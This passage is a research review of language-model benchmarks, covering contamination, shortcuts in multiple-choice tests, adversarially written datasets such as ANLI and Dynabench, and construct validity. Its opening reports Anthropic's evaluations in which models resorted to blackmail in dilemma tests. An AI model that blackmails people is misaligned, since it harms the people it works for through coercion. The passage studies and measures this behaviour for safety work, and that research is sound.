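| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models do equally well on these tests. Anthropic also ran a broader automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared.

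This resembles the result of training SQuAD models on AddSent's distracting sentences, where scores rose on new examples of the same construction but much less on others. The comparison here is harder to interpret because the advice dataset differed in more than its subject. Claude had also rewritten every reply in it to fit the company's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, so changing the setting was clearly not enough. Some of the advantage on the audit may also come from better replies. Rewriting the replies to the similar dilemmas in the same way would have helped to separate the two explanations.

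Another experiment better isolates the effect of variety. The researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded software tools to existing safety exercises, but left the users' requests unchanged. Misbehaviour on the dilemma tests fell somewhat faster during training than with the original exercises.

Training on material quite unlike the tests also improved test results. One model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it trained on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

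Anthropic used the test-like dilemmas to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is only suggestive because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can stop a model from misbehaving on the test without fixing much of the underlying problem.

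## General-purpose language models

SQuAD included training questions as well as a test, and developers trained their models on those questions. Benchmarks for today's large language models usually include only a test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They counted 275 with only a test set, including any that described no split, and 164 that also provide training questions, development questions or both.

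The model's developer now chooses the training data, which typically includes much of the public web. The training data and the test therefore no longer come from a single procedure, but a collection that large can still contain practice at the same kind of task, other tests with the same quirks, or the test questions themselves. Any of these can raise a model's score by more than it raises the ability the test is meant to measure. Outsiders can rarely check for these problems. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public statistics on how far their training data overlaps with the tests, and that third parties can't measure the overlap without access to the data.

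### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, even if the model never sees a test question. Some developers add instructions and worked answers to the web text they train on. Others rewrite part of that text as questions and answers, or choose the mix of sources that gives the best benchmark results.

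Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on two benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation:

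$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

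They then gave all 56 models the same extra training before testing them again. This training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and $\theta$ became too small to distinguish from zero. Scores still rose with computing power, so the extra training hadn't pushed every model to the same ceiling.

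A reverse experiment supports this explanation. When only some of the older models received the extra training, they gained an advantage over the rest similar to the one the newer models had. Another round of training for both groups removed this advantage.

Memorised test questions could also have given newer models an advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees no list of options and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same options under letters, as MMLU does. When the researchers put MMLU into the cloze format, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Memorising the answers should have helped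 in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice tests.

Models seem to learn this skill separately from the facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a model through training and found that it could complete factual sentences after 70,000 steps but couldn't answer multiple-choice questions until 99,000. The model took much longer to learn to judge whether a statement was true.

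The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model that has practised on thousands of word problems may really be better at solving them, which is what GSM8K tests. In that case its score is accurate but a poor guide to how well the developer's methods would work on tasks the model hasn't practised.

The adjustment also changed which models looked best. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved by 21. The best score for a given amount of computing power had appeared to improve since November 2023, but the adjustment reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its original size.

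*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) later found a similar effect in models trained for reasoning. Fine-tuned models outscored their base models by 27% on average, but the difference almost vanished once reinforcement learning at test time had made the models equally familiar with the task. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

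Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating and doubt that anyone could ban it. They recommend training every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing scores. This requires computing power and suitable training data, which may not exist for many tasks.

### Multiple-choice tests without the question

A model trained on multiple-choice tests may also learn the habits of the people who write them. Researchers can check for this by removing the question and giving the model only the answer options. Similar partial-input tests exposed such habits in natural language inference datasets.

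In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions, along with 5 to 25 examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter would. The largest gain over that baseline was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it chose correctly 58.5% of the time.

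They tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they showed the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer beside all four letters. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering it. Scores were close to the baseline, though this test would miss a model that had memorised the options in a different order.

In the next test, models saw each option by itself and had to say whether it was correct. A model that accepted three options, one of which was right, got a third of a point. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing options as well as judging each by its wording.

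Finally, they asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. They examined 43 ARC items where the model chose the right option and one of the options could answer its invented question. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. A good score from the choices alone therefore doesn't always come from a shallow trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that 12 reasoning models also succeeded without the questions. Their written reasoning included recalled facts and elimination as well as shallow cues, such as choosing the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen.

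A prompted model may miss patterns that it could learn by training on examples. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

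| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

Two of these benchmarks were attempts to remove shortcuts. The first version of TruthfulQA had four options per question, and a model could score well by picking the odd one out. The second version has two, which rules out that trick but evidently leaves others. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly because prompted models did worse on it without the questions. The trained model did better on GoldenSwag than on the full set, so the selection had removed the cues that prompted models used but left many that a trained model could use.

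Machine-written options seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model's score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the correct one.

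These scores show that the benchmarks contain shortcuts, but not how much other models use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown the options without the questions. A model that can see the question may also not need a shortcut, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge.

They propose removing the options, so that the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. On difficult problems from MATH, a set of maths questions, they measured how well several scoring methods agreed with a reliable program that checks written answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Matching by a very small model reached 0.97. The multiple-choice version of the same questions reached 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option for problems they couldn't solve unaided. Shortcuts may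 not explain all of that difference, since a person can also find the right option by trying each one in an equation. Matching also requires questions specific enough to have one identifiable answer.

### Contamination

Web data can also contain the test itself. Developers commonly search their training data for test questions and delete any they find. But *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for matching text can miss paraphrased questions, and that other datasets built from a benchmark can bring its content into the training data. More thorough searches also look for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search can find copies of test items, but it isn't designed to remove training tasks that are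 merely of the same kind.

Someone without access to the training data can instead write new questions and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price that would make Lee $24.

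To match the new problems to GSM8K, the researchers had each writer look at three GSM8K problems and write new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also matched the sizes of the answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems don't seem to be harder.

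The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of the models.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
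| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

The margin of error on the change is about 4 points for Yi-6B-Chat and 2 for GPT-4o. The drops for the first three models are therefore real, while the changes for the leading models of the time could be due to chance. The figures depend on the prompt. When the prompt used worked examples that didn't come from GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost only 2.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.5. Zhang and colleagues report that mostly the same model families showed drops with either prompt.

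Memorised questions don't explain all of the drops. If they did, the models that lost the most points should also have assigned the highest probabilities to the text of GSM8K's test questions, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points although it assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Llemma lost almost nothing, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose between versions of a model by GSM8K score. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including an unnoticed difference in difficulty, and concludes that scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

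Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still got half of GSM1k right. Zhang and colleagues think the leading models avoided a drop mainly because they had learned to do the arithmetic, so having seen the test helped them little. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

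Contamination can have much larger effects on small models. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, checked AfriXNLI, a language inference test for African languages. Its makers built it by translating part of XNLI, an older test, and 1,047 of its 1,050 English items are identical to XNLI items. Ogunade tested three classifiers trained for inference, with 118 million to 560 million parameters. The table gives their accuracy on the development set, then on the test set.

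| Model | English | French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7 → 76.0 | 92.7 → 72.0 | 89.1 → 62.2 |
| mDeBERTa | 100 → 89.0 | 99.8 → 86.7 | 99.3 → 74.2 |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 97.8 |

MiniLM and mDeBERTa were trained on XNLI's development data, according to their developers, and scored 11 to 27 points lower on the test set. XLM-R-large showed no drop, but it doesn't seem to be a better model, since it scored 52.3% on fifteen African languages that XNLI doesn't cover, slightly below mDeBERTa's 54.5%. Ogunade considers XLM-R-large's XNLI scores consistent with training on both sets, but can't confirm this because the developers don't specify which data they used. Comparing development and test scores exposes a leak only when one of the sets is clean, because if both have leaked, the scores agree and the model looks reliable.

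The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 real problems reported by users of 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A model has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

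The first of the statement's two reasons is contamination. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that the leading models, including its own GPT-5.2, had trained on solutions to the benchmark's problems. The projects are public, so a developer who collects code from the web can easily include the fixes by accident.

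The other reason is that some of the automatic checks reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found this fault in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If correct solutions to all of those problems failed, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models may already have been close to the highest score possible without knowing what the checks required. A score above that would be evidence that a model had been exposed to the solutions.

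### Why new questions do not remove an old bias

A private test prevents contamination by keeping its questions off the web, and a refreshed test by using questions newer than the model's training data. Neither protection is permanent. To test a commercial model, for example, researchers have to send the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues kept some extra GSM1k problems in reserve in case the others leaked that way.

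Both kinds of test make the questions new to the model, but a shortcut will still work if people write or select the new questions in the old way. GSM1k's writers imitated GSM8K so closely that other people could hardly tell the problems apart. This made the comparison fair, but GSM1k probably shares GSM8K's biases as a result. Suppose the solution to nearly every GSM8K problem uses all the numbers given. A model could then do well by combining them all in a sensible way, without working out which ones matter. It would do equally well on GSM1k, so the test would not reveal the shortcut.

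A private version of MMLU-Pro would have the same problem if GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong options again, because its style would still make them easier to identify. Faulty checks can also recur in a replacement benchmark. After recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited it as well and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Legal benchmarks provide an example of bias in the marking. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that none grades a model on which version of a law it applies. More than half of the 156,650 Thai court decisions they checked cite law that has since changed. If a benchmark's makers take new cases from old decisions and ignore the date when marking answers, a model can still earn credit for applying the wrong version of the law.

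### Construct validity

A test can be free of contamination and still lack construct validity, which for Bean and colleagues depends on how well its score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. A high score is good evidence of how well a model does the task. To draw conclusions about the phenomenon, one also needs reasons to think that the task represents it well.

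Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks. In 78.2% of the papers, the makers define what they are trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53.4% of the papers include any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many of these judgements are subjective, and agreement between two experts who read the same paper was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

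They also found that 39.3% of the benchmarks rely at least partly on whatever questions were easily available, which can introduce an unintended bias. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made from these questions may not predict how well a model handles more difficult numbers. Using new AIME questions each year would solve the contamination problem but would not remove this bias.

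They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths questions and object mainly when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. They also cite GSM1k as showing "significant performance drops" that probably indicate contamination, but they omit that the leading models showed no drop and the evidence that memorisation wasn't the only cause.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, distinguish two ways construct validity can fail. A benchmark lacks content validity if its questions cover only part of the ability it claims to measure. Benchmarks lack convergent validity if they claim to measure the same ability but rank models differently. To help people check for both problems, they built a search tool that takes a description of a use case and finds relevant questions in more than 20 collections of benchmarks.

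A search for questions about programming in Go found far fewer than a search for Python, so a model's score for "programming" may mostly reflect its ability in Python. Diddee and colleagues found that the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on questions that asked them to complete a text. The two tests used different questions, so some of the change in ranking may come from the content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions the same and also found that changing the format changed which models looked better. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a model for its knowledge of Hinduism would reach opposite conclusions from two tests that both seem relevant.

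### Where the old SQuAD failures have gone

Language models have largely stopped relying on the crude matching that Jia and Liang exposed in 2017. The strongly distracting passages that Amiraz and colleagues tested in 2025 lowered newer models' scores by far fewer points than AddSent's sentences had lowered the scores of 2017 models. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the weakness is clearly smaller.

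Models have improved less at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets. These go beyond SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to include questions with false premises, missing details, outdated information or answers that nobody knows. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, the subjects they had been trained in.

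SQuAD 1.1 guaranteed that every question had an answer, which suggests a possible explanation. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with a known solution and reward them for reaching it, so these problems carry the same guarantee. If this is the cause, adding unsolvable problems to the training should help, much as the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 did.

Early SQuAD models may never have checked whether an answer existed, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved and still fail to abstain. Both studies of abstention tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

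## Test items written to defeat models

The distracting sentences added to SQuAD and the sentence pairs in HANS both exposed shortcuts, but researchers first had to work out what each shortcut was. Another approach leaves that work to the people who write the test items. A person writes an item and a model answers it immediately. The writer keeps trying until the model gets an item wrong. Other people then attempt that item, and it enters the test only if they agree with the writer. Researchers call such items adversarially written.

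Suppose the model is the invented one that always returns the first date in a passage. After a few attempts, a writer will start asking about later dates, even without knowing how the model picks its answers, and the finished test will contain no question on which the shortcut works. The first date may still be correct nine times in ten in the training data, but the test no longer shares that bias.

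The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions also tried to make wrong answers tempting, but they had no model to test the questions on. They got no warning that a word like "never" revealed that a question was unanswerable, and their questions went into the dataset whether or not a model could handle them.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

ANLI is the inference test on which current models lose more of their advantage when nouns are removed. The crowdworkers who built it received a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. *Adversarial NLI* reports that they saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then labelled each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The test sets contain only model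 errors that people confirmed.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and had the writers try to fool it. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model later trained on data from all three rounds and on older datasets. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Round | Model to beat | Confirmed errors, share of all attempts | Average tries per passage | RoBERTa's later accuracy |
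|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4% |

The third round used more varied texts, including news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell to 6.9%. The same RoBERTa model scored about 91% on MNLI.

The procedure removed the clues found in SNLI and MNLI. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses from those datasets scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than guessing. But a classifier trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, so ANLI's writers evidently had habits too, and these reached both the training and the test sets. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa did only two or three points better with the passage than without it. The ANLI paper concludes that the items are extremely hard. Most of RoBERTa's small margin over guessing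 in those rounds could have come from the hypothesis alone.

To limit such effects, they used some writers' items only in the test set. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on those items and 53.7% on the whole test, so it had gained little from learning particular writers' styles. This precaution would not remove habits that all the writers shared.

### Three adversaries on SQuAD passages

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach with SQuAD's passages and format. The researchers trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD 1.1 and had crowdworkers write 12,000 questions to defeat each model. A question counted as defeating the model if the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less against the writer's. The researchers removed a question from the development and test sets if none of three other people gave the same answer as the writer.

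| Model to beat | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | People's F1 on the test questions | Exact match of a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 78.5 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 73.7 | 16.1 |

Writers working against RoBERTa wrote fewer questions that the matching rule can answer. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in their questions. Fewer of their questions had dates, names or numbers as answers.

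The last column shows how much of the difficulty depended on the particular trained copy used. The copy that the writers faced has an exact match score of zero, because they discarded every question it got right. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and the new copies had exact match scores of 12% to 19%. They suggest using several models at once as the adversary.

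Questions written against a weak model also become less difficult as models improve. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human 78.5, but only 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives SWAG as another example, a multiple-choice test built by filtering out items that existing models could solve. Most models did poorly on SWAG when it came out, but BERT soon solved it.

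### Dynabench

If every test goes out of date, researchers can keep writing new ones. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a public website for this, run by Facebook's AI research group with several universities. Anyone could write examples to try to fool a current model, other people checked the ones that succeeded, and developers could train on the results before the next round. The main measure was the share of all examples that were confirmed model errors.

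| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates between tasks, because the models and interfaces differed. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers count attempts. Almost all the inference examples came from the three rounds of ANLI, and the ANLI paper reports a rate of 9.5% for those rounds, so the two papers must have counted attempts differently.

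The platform soon grew into a more general service. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a system that runs uploaded models directly and measures their speed, memory use and robustness. *Dynatask* (2022) describes tools for setting up new tasks. ANLI was meant to keep changing, but researchers went on using it as a fixed test, as Madaan and colleagues did in 2024 and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did in 2026.

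### A randomised comparison

Kiela and colleagues also hoped that adversarial questions would make good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups wrote about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages for a base pay of 75 cents per passage. Workers trying to fool a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled it.

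The researchers built three training sets of equal size from the same passages. The first contained only questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written, whether or not BERT had answered them correctly. The third contained ordinary questions. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa, which was not used when the questions were written, after training on each set. The averages weight every dataset equally.

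| Test questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, average of three sets | 45.5 | 46.2 | 36.8 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| Twelve outside datasets, average | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests, including DROP, whose makers had also used a model as an adversary. On most of the twelve outside datasets, it did worse than training on ordinary questions. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the twelve.

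The middle column separates the effect of asking workers to fool a model from the effect of keeping only their successes. On the outside datasets, RoBERTa scored 1.9 points lower when trained on a random sample of the workers' attempts, and another 4.6 points lower when trained only on the successful ones. On the *Beat the AI* questions, the random attempts helped as much as the successful ones. The benefit therefore came from how people write when they are trying to fool a model, and most of the harm came from keeping only the successes.

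This experiment shows how much questions change when workers try to fool a model. In the development sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about something else. The experiment was on training data, so it doesn't directly show that adversarial questions make bad tests.

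### What a test loses

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial tests because a reading test should cover everything a reader has to do, including finding dates. Keeping only the questions that an existing model gets wrong removes whatever that model already does well. If it is good at finding dates, a later model that is bad at finding them would lose few points.

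They also argue that such tests favor models that differ from the adversary, even if they are no better. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 ordinary questions correctly and never miss the same one. If a researcher keeps only the 20 questions the first model missed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although they are equally good.

The effect is milder in the ANLI results. When trained on the same data, RoBERTa scored 6.2 points higher than XLNet on the first round, where writers had tried to fool BERT, but 1.8 and 3.9 points lower on the next two, where they had tried to fool RoBERTa. In *Beat the AI*, after training on all the data, BERT did slightly better than RoBERTa on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, and RoBERTa did better on those written to fool BERT.

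Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this penalty with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model in turn to filter MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests automatically, without writing new items. The method trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on those that remain.

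When Phang and colleagues filtered a test set with a pretrained model and then tested that same model, it almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Stronger filters also made the rankings less stable. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI development set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The scores were then so close together that a few items could change the order. The evidence about human-written tests is weaker, since only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for ANLI or *Beat the AI*, and Phang and colleagues describe only signs of the same penalty there.

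Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this and call unnatural data "a real risk". Their main defence is that the worst case matters more than the average case if people are going to rely on a model in critical settings. They also propose several safeguards:

- Use several architectures as adversaries at once. ANLI's fourth round used two. They admit that this cannot guarantee a fair test for a model that doesn't exist yet.
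- Test on every earlier round and on good ordinary tests as well, so that a model cannot improve on the latest round by forgetting what it could do before.
- Give writers real text to edit. In the sentiment task, people who started from a sentence in an actual review produced more varied language than people who started from nothing.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled the kinds of inference in all three of ANLI's development sets. This partly helps with coverage, because researchers can see which kinds the sets contain and score a model on each separately.

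Kiela and colleagues recommend training on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data. Bartolo and colleagues found that adding adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set did not lower RoBERTa's score on SQuAD itself, which was 86.3 F1 without them and at least 86.5 with them. Mixing was less successful on outside data. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, RoBERTa averaged 55.8 F1 on the twelve outside datasets after training with the questions that had fooled BERT, and 61.4 after training with ordinary ones. The added questions narrowed the gap only from 6.5 points to 5.6. More rounds may help, since Phang and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues in which models trained on many successive rounds did better.

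The two sides agree more about testing than their papers suggest. Bowman and Dahl accept occasional contests that compare how hard several systems are to fool, as long as an ordinary test remains the routine measure. Each system faces its own attackers, so the test's contents don't depend on a single model's weaknesses. They would put most of the effort into better ordinary tests, with wider coverage, more reliable labels and many more items. This would be expensive, because they estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Adversarial items cost more each, at about $1.00 for ANLI compared with $0.64 for validated MNLI items, but a harder test needs fewer of them.

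### Why selecting for failure selects for wrong labels

A model "fails" an item if its answer differs from the answer key, even when the key is wrong. Choosing items that models fail therefore collects faulty items along with difficult ones.

Suppose people draft 1,000 items and 5% have a wrong answer key. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound items correctly, and the researchers discard those 760, leaving 190. If the model's answers never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty items remain too. The test then has 240 items, of which 50, or 21%, are faulty, so a perfect model would score 79%.

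In general, if a share $e$ of the drafts is faulty and the model answers a share $a$ of the sound ones correctly, the faulty share of the finished test is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

The share of faulty items rises as models improve. If a model answers 95% of the sound items correctly, just over half of the items in the finished test are faulty, even though the writers were no more careless than before.

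Having other people check the items can undo this. If checkers catch 40 of the 50 faulty items and reject no sound ones, 10 of the remaining 200 are faulty, which is the original 5%. On ANLI, where people had confirmed every test item, an expert considered only 3% to 4% of a sample of development items ambiguous or debatable. In *Beat the AI*, 12% of the questions written against BiDAF failed the human check, compared with 15% for BERT and 17% for RoBERTa. The formula predicts such a rise, though the later questions may also have been harder for people to answer.

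Automatic filtering has no such check after the selection. Phang and colleagues examined the labels that five people had originally given each of the filtered MNLI and SNLI items. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less those people had agreed about the surviving items. The comparison between models therefore depends most on items that people dispute, although low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

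### Humanity's Last Exam

Human checking works best when the checkers find the items easy. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions at the limit of expert knowledge, where few people can check an answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Leading models attempted each question before it could be submitted, and the organisers rejected those the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers examined the rest, followed by the organisers and other experts.

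The models of the time scored poorly on the finished exam and were usually confident in their wrong answers. Phan and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of a large gap between models and experts. Some of that gap comes from the selection process, because the organisers excluded questions that such models could answer. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but if those questions went through the same selection, they should contain similar faults.

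A question with a faulty answer key would easily have passed the first step, and the later steps were weaker than ANLI's. Reviewers had five minutes to check the question writer's reasoning, while ANLI's checkers only had to read a passage and a sentence. Phan and colleagues later offered the public a bounty for reporting errors and had students audit the questions.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a more systematic audit. Among the questions that failed its first stage, auditors found the answer invalid or uncertain much more often than the question, and the written reasoning was the weakest part in every subject. Selecting questions that models fail lets through sound questions with wrong answers. However, the pattern doesn't prove that the selection caused the errors, because very difficult questions are also easy for their writers to get wrong. The findings cover only the questions that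 failed the first stage, so they are not error rates for the whole exam.

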